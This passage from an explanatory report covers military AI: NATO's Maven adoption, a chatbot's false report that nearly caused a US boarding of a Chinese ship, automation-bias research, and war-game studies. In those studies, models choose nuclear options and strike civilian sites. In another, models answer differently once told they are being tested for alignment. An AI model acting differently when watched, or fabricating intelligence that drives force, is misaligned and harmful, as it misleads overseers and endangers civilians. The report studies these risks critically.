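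NATO began using Maven in headquarters rather than combat units. The system was running at the headquarters in Belgium and another in Brunssum, the Netherlands, when Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do". By August 2025, staff were using it across Allied Command Operations, and *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes staff learning to use it in the alliance's largest exercises. Those exercises could provide better evidence than the purchase announcement if NATO published how often Maven's suggestions were wrong.

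NATO did not say in its announcement who controls the data that members contribute, which language models the platform uses or who can change those models. These details matter more since the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, because a dispute in Washington could force Palantir to replace a model that NATO staff are satisfied with.

NATO is holding a competition to choose a data platform for its air command. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards* says that Palantir, Anduril and Athea will each install a platform for NATO to test in realistic missions, after which it will choose one. NATO can therefore compare suppliers on the same tasks, a chance it did not have with Maven.

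### US help to Ukraine and the Gulf states

A partner can benefit from Maven without owning it, as Ukraine did in 2022. On its busiest day that year, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine the location of a possible Russian target every five and a half minutes on average. The AI involved was mainly image recognition, because Maven did not yet include language models.

In this arrangement, one country finds a target and another fires at it. If Ukrainian gunners received only coordinates, they could not tell that snow had caused the software to make a mistake or that an analyst had doubts. They could send a drone to look, but that takes time. They might also be the first to discover an error, and would then have to report it to the Americans.

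The Washington Institute cites a report that US Central Command also used a "Maven-like tool" to help Saudi Arabia develop targets and share intelligence against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates is more open, but its stated purpose is further from combat. CENTCOM (2026) announced Task Force Talon Synapse on 28 July as its first military AI task force with a single partner country. About 20 Americans and Emiratis will work in Abu Dhabi on AI for intelligence support, the protection of critical infrastructure and monitoring of regional security. Khaleej Times' *UAE-US military AI task force launches after years of joint technology testing* (2026) reports that the task force launched in August. In a 2023 exercise, the two navies used AI to classify nearby ships in images from five uncrewed boats, and the Americans used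 the new data to train their software further. In July 2026 the United States eased export controls on advanced computing and some military technology for the Emirates.

CENTCOM has not said which AI systems the task force will develop or use. Targeting is not among its stated tasks, but "intelligence support" is broad enough to include it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Supplier | Task | Who approves an attack | Independently verified |
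|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Gospel and Lavender | Israeli military | Propose buildings, rate people | Israeli officers; accounts of how carefully conflict | Some functions and data, but not the error rate or approval times |
| Israel: Azure and GPT-4 | Microsoft, with OpenAI's model | Translate, transcribe and search intelligence | Israeli officers | Purchases, but not the effect on particular strikes |
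| Ukraine, 2022 | US Army, using Palantir's platform | Locate possible Russian targets | Presumably Ukrainian commanders | Little; the daily totals come from the US side |
| NATO | Palantir | Combine intelligence, targeting and planning | Not stated in the announcement | Purchase and installation confirmed by NATO, but not performance |
| US–UAE task force | Not named | Intelligence, infrastructure protection and monitoring | No role in attacks announced | Launch confirmed by the UAE embassy, but not the systems |

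Purchases are easier to verify than approvals because they leave contracts and invoices, which officials can announce and employees can leak. An officer's actions in the 20 seconds before a strike may be recorded only as a line in a classified log. The public knows more about Israeli approvals because several officers described them, so the lack of similar testimony from NATO's headquarters is not evidence that its staff check targets more carefully.

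## How false outputs get past human review

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people familiar with it. If the sources are right, a language model introduced this error, whereas the false label in the Minab strike was years old and came from people.

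### From a query to aircraft in the air

Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

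Commanders acted on the chatbot's misidentification of the cargo. Military aircraft took off, and two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error, and called off the boarding.

Most accounts say the chatbot combined the public and secret material, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it both. An analyst who supplied the documents already had everything needed to check the answer, but one who relied on the chatbot to find them may never have read some of them.

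### What is still unknown

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name, the exact date and the model are not public. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not find out what the cargo really was and did not say where the ship was going.

CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, because the military runs commercial models on its own networks. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", Hindustan Times reported. The material was secret and GenAI.mil is only for unclassified work, so either the analyst used a tool on a classified network or someone put secrets into a system not approved for them.

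Nobody has explained why officials took that closer look. If they take one before every boarding, the procedure worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the US military was lucky. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is also unclear which checks the report had already passed, and whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not answer CNN's questions. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* includes a later statement from a Pentagon official, who neither confirmed nor denied the story. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

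The military could check most of this account against its own records, such as the chat log, the documents behind the answer, the drafts of the report and the times of the orders. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to investigate this case and the Minab strike. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats also cited the ship in a letter to President Trump and asked for a briefing by 11 November. The lawmakers' letters rely on press reports, so they do not corroborate CNN's sources.

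### How a wrong answer came to look like intelligence

A chatbot can get a ship's cargo wrong by inventing an item that is not on the manifest, misreading a real item, or attributing a true fact about one ship to another. CNN wrote that the chatbot "misidentified" the material, which best fits a misreading but does not rule out the other errors.

Suppose the manifest lists vacuum pumps. A public article says uranium enrichment plants use such pumps, and an intercepted message mentions the buyer's name in a conversation about Iran. All three documents could be genuine and the chatbot's conclusion could still be false, because ordinary factories use vacuum pumps too. An analyst who only checked that the documents existed would find nothing wrong.

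The mixture of public and secret material may have made the claim more convincing. Intelligence officers have good reason to trust a conclusion more when two independent kinds of source support it. But in the invented case, the article doesn't mention this ship and the message doesn't mention pumps, so only the chatbot's answer connects the ship to the pumps.

The second use of AI then made the claim look like ordinary intelligence. A standard report used to take an analyst some time to write, so a reader could assume that someone had thought about the evidence. A language model can produce a report in the same format in seconds. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, observes that earlier technology mostly changed what analysts received, while people still did the reasoning and writing. Generative AI can also supply the hypothesis, the summary and the narrative.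 In the ship case, AI apparently supplied both the conclusion and the report presenting it.

US intelligence agencies have writing rules that could have exposed the problem. McMahon (2024), in a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, asks whether AI can follow them. One requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and another requires them to consider alternatives. A report that followed both would have quoted the manifest entry and discussed innocent explanations for it, so commanders could have seen how much of the claim was inference.

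Some officials also blamed time pressure, telling CNN that AI was pushing analysts to produce and share intelligence faster (Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*). Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny (Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*). These are insiders' impressions, and older officials have often complained about younger ones. The lack of a common rule is a more concrete problem. Different parts of the military use different tools, and officials told CNN that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

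Intelligence agencies already knew of the risk. In 2024 they thought generative AI should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). That March, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another article in the CIA's journal, warned that agencies could become vulnerable by depending on it too much. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, was among the senior officers who voiced caution in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), published in May. It is not known whether he had heard about the ship by then.

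One of CNN's sources said hallucinations like the one about the ship had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The number of users makes this easy to believe. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and sent tens of millions of prompts. If they sent 20 million and only one answer in 1,000 contained a serious falsehood, there would be 20,000 such answers. Most would concern office work and do little harm. But an uncaught false report looks the same as a true one, so outsiders can learn only about errors that someone noticed.

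### Why most alerts about rare targets can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It finds 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900. That makes 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so only 31 percent of the alerts are right. The developer could still truthfully advertise that the software finds 90 percent of military objects and clears 98 percent of civilian ones.

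The calculation is different for planned targeting because staff usually start from files on known sites rather than from everything in view. The table compares the wide search with two hypothetical alternatives with the same error rates. In one, a second, independent sensor examines every alert from the wide search. In the other, the software examines only 1,000 suspected sites, half of which are military.

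| | Wide search | Wide search, then a second sensor | List of suspected sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 10,000 | 288 alerts from the first search | 1,000 |
| Military objects among them | 100 | 90 | 500 |
| True alerts | 90 | 81 | 450 |
| False alerts | 198 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 95% | 98% |

The second sensor helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both mistake the same kind of farm shed for a bunker, the second will confirm the error. The list can also be wrong because the files were inaccurate to begin with, which the software's performance does not show. When 98 percent of alerts are right, a reviewer may approve dozens in a row before seeing a false one, which prepares them poorly to spot it.

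Nuclear components are much rarer on cargo ships than military vehicles are in a war zone. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries them, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. An alarm is more likely to be true if the analyst had a particular reason to ask about that ship, but a commander who receives only the finished report cannot tell how many other ships were checked.

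### How much time a reviewer has

Review also takes time. If a force strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly what The Washington Institute reports for the first day in Iran, ten teams dividing the targets and working without a break would have 14.4 minutes to review each one. The figure of ten teams is hypothetical, because the number that reviewed targets for that campaign is not public.

In real operations, staff can examine most fixed targets long before the first strike. If the same ten teams had started 30 days earlier, they would have had 7.2 hours for each target. They could also spend less time on well-documented targets. On the day itself, five minutes each for 900 of those would leave 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. But this works only if staff can tell which targets need more attention, and the school in Minab was on file as a military site. An early review also goes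 out of date, so someone still has to check for changes shortly before the attack.

Extra time helps little without people who know what to look for. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). Commanders have a legal duty to take precautions before an attack, but they don't get more reviewers just because software proposes more targets.

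### What experiments show about automation bias

People can have enough time and the right information and still accept a machine's mistake. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. All had instruments that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time.

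Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied the question in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

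This finding fits the complaint about young analysts who are used to chatbots, if that familiarity gives them only a little knowledge. But the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Professionals may be more careful, or under more pressure to agree.

Experiments with language models have mostly studied other professions. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. They designed one task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong, because the correct answer depended on interview notes that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with AI. Like the analyst's task, it involved combining sources that seemed to point to an obvious conclusion.

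Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already been trained in AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The doctors given flawed advice had an average diagnostic score of 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given correct advice. They evidently rejected many of the errors, or their score would have fallen much further. So human review catches mistakes, but a process that relies on one reader will let some through.

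### Which remedies would have helped with the ship

**Source tracing** means linking each claim to the passage that supports it. If the chatbot had invented the cargo, a reader could have followed a link to the manifest and found the error in seconds. A link would have helped less if the chatbot had misread the manifest, because it would lead to a real entry for pumps, and the reader would need to know what else the pumps are used for. The links would also have to be preserved when the analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a report. Some readers may lack the clearance to open the intercepts, but if the sentences a model wrote were labeled, those readers would at least know what to ask about.

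A second review finally stopped the boarding, which is good evidence for having one earlier. But adding another person is not enough. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. A second analyst who starts from the finished report may accept its conclusion. It would be safer to give that person the manifest and the intercepts without the first answer and ask what the ship is carrying. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar point when he called for the traditional practice of checking information against several sources (Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). A second chatbot would be a weaker check because the same documents could mislead it too.

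**Showing uncertainty** might have made commanders ask for more evidence before sending up aircraft. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. US intelligence analysts are supposed to write "likely" only for a probability of 55 to 80 percent, but a model can write it without having estimated any probability. A second model that edits the text can also delete the word.

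The evidence for **training** is mixed. In the follow-up flight experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. The ship case involved a wrong statement rather than an omission, so this kind of training might have helped. General lessons in using AI seem less promising. Consultants who received an introduction to writing prompts did no better on the misleading task than those who had only the model, and the Pakistani doctors had all been trained in using AI.

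Banning chatbots for some tasks would have prevented the false report, provided that the analyst obeyed. But people would have to read every manifest themselves, and they might miss a real shipment among thousands of ordinary ones. A narrower rule would let a chatbot suggest which ships deserve attention but forbid any report from repeating its conclusion until a person has confirmed it in the original documents. This would keep most of the chatbot's benefit for searching. It would add perhaps an hour to a report that could lead to an armed boarding, which seems a short delay when the ship takes days to reach port.

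These measures could be combined, and the narrow rule with a blind second review looks strongest for this case. The senators wrote in their letter that tradecraft rules should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Neither measure would guarantee this, and human analysts have never met such a standard for their own errors.

### Whether people do better without AI

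In 1993, US intelligence made a very similar mistake without a chatbot. It said the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying two ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a weeks-long standoff, inspectors searched the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam, with Americans present, and found neither chemical. China protested but did not fight. That makes it less certain that the 2026 report "almost started a war", although an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

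People can also watch a target for hours and misread it. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a car by drone for about eight hours, believing its driver was planning a bomb attack. They then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other failures, and recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge its assumptions. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, even though the ship's own equipment correctly recorded it as climbing.

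In a more recent but less clear example, US Southern Command paused its strikes on suspected drug boats in late June 2026. It resumed them in August with revised guidance to "enhance positive identification" of the boats, according to an inspector general's report quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The revision suggests the command saw room for improvement, but it does not prove that any particular boat was innocent, and nothing in the account indicates that AI was involved.

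These cases show that an imperfect chatbot is worth using if it makes analysts more accurate, or equally accurate and faster. They do not show that chatbots do this, because nobody has published error rates for intelligence reports with and without AI. A model's mistakes may also spread further than a tired analyst's, because hundreds of analysts who use the same model may all misread the same kind of manifest entry. But a developer who finds that fault can correct it for everyone in the next version, which is much harder to do with people.

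The Pentagon could measure the difference by testing analysts on old manifests from ships where inspectors later confirmed the cargo. It could give half the analysts a chatbot as well as the documents and the other half only the documents, allow both groups the same amount of time, and count missed shipments and false alarms. To reproduce the conditions of spring 2026, the test would have to include very few ships with illicit cargo, and the analysts would have to be told that a commander was waiting.

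## How the models answer questions about war and escalation

When staff ask a language model what to do in a crisis, such as whether the navy should board a ship suspected of carrying nuclear components, there is usually no correct answer to compare its advice with, as there would be for a question about the ship's cargo. Researchers therefore study how often the model recommends force and what makes it recommend more or less.

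A model's leaning towards escalation can matter even when a person makes the decision. Suppose a rival shoots down a US drone and an officer asks a model for three possible responses. One model proposes a protest, an escorted flight and a cyberattack on the radar. Another proposes the cyberattack, a missile strike on the radar and a strike on the whole air-defence network. The commander can choose any of the three, but the mildest option on the second list is the harshest on the first. Automation bias adds to the effect, and a hurried staff may not write a list of its own.

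The Pentagon wants models to do this kind of work. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes Thunderforge, a project by Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to draft plans and orders for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific and war-game the options. But the experiments so far mostly measure models' answers, and Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, leave the question of whether such answers change people's decisions to future research.

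### The experiments of 2024

Two experiments from 2024 started most of this research. In one, Rivera and colleagues had a single model play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

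Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the scenario changed. Most later experiments lack a human comparison like this one.

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, so the rates they found are only of historical interest, but the general worry has persisted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Later researchers also used real countries, asked each question several times and looked at decisions other than escalation. Their results make it much harder to call any model simply "hawkish".

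### A benchmark of nuclear decisions

Two specialists in international security wrote 151 short scenarios for the benchmark. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. The others concern arms-control agreements, another country's nuclear programme, or whether to build nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues put different countries in the deciding role and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

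The escalation questions offered five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers chose the threat. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. But Gemini also chose no escalation most often, in 58 percent of its answers.

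A model's behaviour in a crisis did not predict its other answers, so an evaluation that covers only crises would miss much of how it behaves. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, every model answered no at least 99 percent of the time.

The nuclear share varied widely with the country making the decision. Averaged across models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This may reflect real policy rather than prejudice, because some states threaten early nuclear use and others promise never to strike first. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. The low American figure may reassure US staff, but they could also use a model to predict what an adversary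 will do. If the model predicts North Korean nuclear threats too readily, staff may prepare for a threat that never comes. The benchmark tested recommendations, not predictions, so it does not show whether models make this mistake.

Several of the researchers who wrote the benchmark work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military planning software. The team published the prompts and responses, so anyone can check the counts.

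### The same question five times

When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched 43 percent of the time. The figure was 72 percent for Gemini and 25 percent for DeepSeek. These figures make the models look less consistent than they are, because five identical answers are a demanding standard. A model that gave the same answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time.

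However, at least four of the five answers matched on only 67 percent of prompts, compared with the 84 percent expected if every prompt were like that. The models evidently answered some questions consistently and split almost evenly on others, and an officer who asks a question only once cannot tell which kind it is.

Some of the differences were between neighbouring options, such as threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24 percent of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of the prompts, and most of its nuclear answers came from them, so its high nuclear rate partly reflects instability. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

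### Simulated nuclear crises

Simulated games can show how models respond to a rival's moves, which a single question cannot. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, and the 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

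At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, a figure widely repeated in the news. Counting games makes nuclear use look more common than counting actions does. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions. An average game had about 31 actions, so if each had an 11 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 97 percent of games would include at least one.

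The critique also objects to the game's accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps more severe, never with a milder one. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports this clearly, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing" to start an all-out nuclear war, which his own results contradict.

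Payne's finding about deadlines holds up better. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight that had a deadline. It typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing in the open-ended games, but went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike when there was a deadline. Payne gave deadlines only to certain scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result still matters to a military staff, because an air headquarters works to a 24-hour cycle and most of its questions come with a deadline.

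No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender. A simpler explanation is that the models may have been playing the part they were given. The game had a winner, one leader's profile described him as unpredictable, and at least one scenario included the words "this opportunity may not come again". People might not have surrendered either. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

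### Unlawful targets

Drinkall studied what a model chooses to attack, a question closer to Maven's daily work. He ran 90 simulations with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six nations for 14 turns, and each nation took three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five attacks on military targets, five on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

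Every model attacked civilian sites in some simulations. Llama did so in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. On average, Llama made 3.5 such attacks per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. Each simulation allowed 252 actions, and random choice would have produced about 42 attacks on civilian sites. The models therefore strongly avoided these attacks, though even one attack on a refugee camp is unacceptable.

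The attacks also became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or mixed-use target a casualty estimate based on three past attacks. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, but they rose for all three models, and a test made up of isolated questions would not have shown the increase.

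Half of the actions on the list were attacks, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The labels were also accurate, which they may not be in real targeting. The school in Minab was on file as a military site, so a model that would never knowingly attack a school could still have recommended striking it. Drinkall's test measures whether a model avoids known civilian sites. Testing whether it would notice an incorrect file would require putting old or contradictory records in the prompt.

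### What happens when models are told about the test

A model may also answer differently because somebody is testing it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war aimed at forcing another government to change its policy. Each prompt described five facts as "low" or "high", which makes 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times, then ten more times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". That produced 12,800 ratings.

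The sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models. It also changed which facts affected the ratings most. The table shows how far the ratings moved when each fact changed from low to high. These shifts are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a model's ratings were spread, to account for the narrower range of ratings with the sentence.

| Fact that changes from low to high | Effect on the rating | Size without the sentence | Size with it |
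|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Raises it | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | Lowers it | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | Raises it | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | Lowers it | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | Lowers it | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success was the most important fact for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims mattered most for 12. But the average weight on civilian victims barely rose, and the increase could be due to chance. Civilian victims ranked higher mainly because the models gave less weight to domestic support and the probability of success.

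This does not show that the models were hiding anything. The sentence mentions human values, so it may have worked as an instruction to be humane, and Chupilkin cannot separate that effect from that of the word "tested". Either way, if evaluators state the purpose of a test in the prompt and the working prompt has no such statement, they are measuring behaviour that the staff may never see.

Keeping the sentence in every working prompt might reduce recommendations for war, but it could also make the advice less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rating fell from 26.8 to 0.06, so it rejected war whatever the facts were. That may be the right answer to a question about attacking a country over its policies, but a model that rates every option zero would not help military staff compare ways to defend an ally.

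### Reducing escalation with settings and prompts

Elbaum and Panter tested simpler remedies that an ordinary user could apply. They reran Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and changed either its temperature or its instructions. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and a lower setting makes it choose the most likely words more often.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 percent, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent. Prompting the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent, and asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut it by 28 percent. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by 8 percent, so in this test asking the model to work through the problem helped more than giving it a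 summary of research.

Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt. They were already rare without it, at 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across ten games with eight nations. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the prompt prevents nuclear use.

The temperature result may not carry over to other models, because lowering the temperature makes extreme answers rarer if a model seldom gives them but more common if it already favors them. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next word and then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a model has to answer "threat" or "talks" in one word. If the probability of "threat" is 10 percent, halving the temperature cuts it to about 1 percent. If it is 60 percent, it rises to about 69 percent.

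Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too limited to support that. It covers one model, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. They do show that escalation rates depend partly on the user, so better instructions could have lowered some of the alarming figures from earlier experiments.

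Instructions can also make some models more likely to give nuclear answers. In the nuclear benchmark, sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points, GPT's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models showed no significant change.

### From a test to a real headquarters

Even the language of the question can matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that three Claude models launched nuclear weapons 52 times in two English scenarios but only 5 times in 180 runs of the same scenarios in Japanese. Other models launched almost every time in any language. One was GPT-5.2, which two of the other experiments also tested.

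| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses for a real nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a leader trying to defeat a rival | At least once in 64% of games, counting accidents |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Decide on a nuclear launch in several scenarios and languages | 93–100% of runs |

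These figures measure different things, and a single game contains many decisions, but they show that a rate means little without the prompt that produced it. Someone could cite one figure to call GPT-5.2 safe and another to call it reckless. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Chupilkin's drop of 13.4 points is therefore better evidence than either of the two averages it was calculated from.

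Fixed options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" did not allow. A real military staff could also consult allies, send a private message or wait for better intelligence.

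Without a correct answer or a group of experts for comparison, nobody can say whether a nuclear share of 8 percent is low or 23 percent is high. Experts might also threaten nuclear force in some of these scenarios, and they would probably disagree with one another.

The experiments also used general-release models, while the Pentagon uses versions such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil. A model might become less restrained if trained to refuse fewer military requests, or more restrained if trained on doctrine and the law of war. Drinkall thinks the risks could plausibly survive retraining because developers find it hard to remove what a model has already learned. That argument supports testing the military versions but isn't evidence of how they behave. The software around a model also affects its behavior, and none of these experiments reproduced the intelligence files, search tools and standing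 instructions that a model works with in Maven.

### What a test before deployment would have to vary

The cloud companies and the Pentagon already test each new model. But to measure its leanings, they would have to run the complete system officers will use, including its instructions and documents, and change one condition at a time. The experiments suggest that the conditions that matter most are the country being advised, the deadline, the language, the wording, the order of the options, the length of the crisis, and any sign that the prompt is a test. Testers should also change facts that ought to affect the answer, such as the number of civilians nearby, to check that the answer changes.

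Testers need to repeat each version of a question many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, testers will miss it 59 percent of the time with five runs and 12 percent of the time with 20. For an answer that appears once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating each version 20 times is feasible. Forty scenarios with three countries, two deadlines, two languages and two wordings would produce 19,200 answers, about a twentieth of the number collected for the nuclear benchmark.

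Testing the people who use the model is slower and more expensive than testing the model alone. Three groups of officers could work through the same crisis, one with the model's list of options, one with the same list in reverse order, and one with no list. If all three groups choose similar responses, the staff is correcting for the model's bias. If the first two groups each favour the options at the top of their list, the model's ranking is influencing the decision, even though an officer signs the order.

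## Rules and checks inside governments

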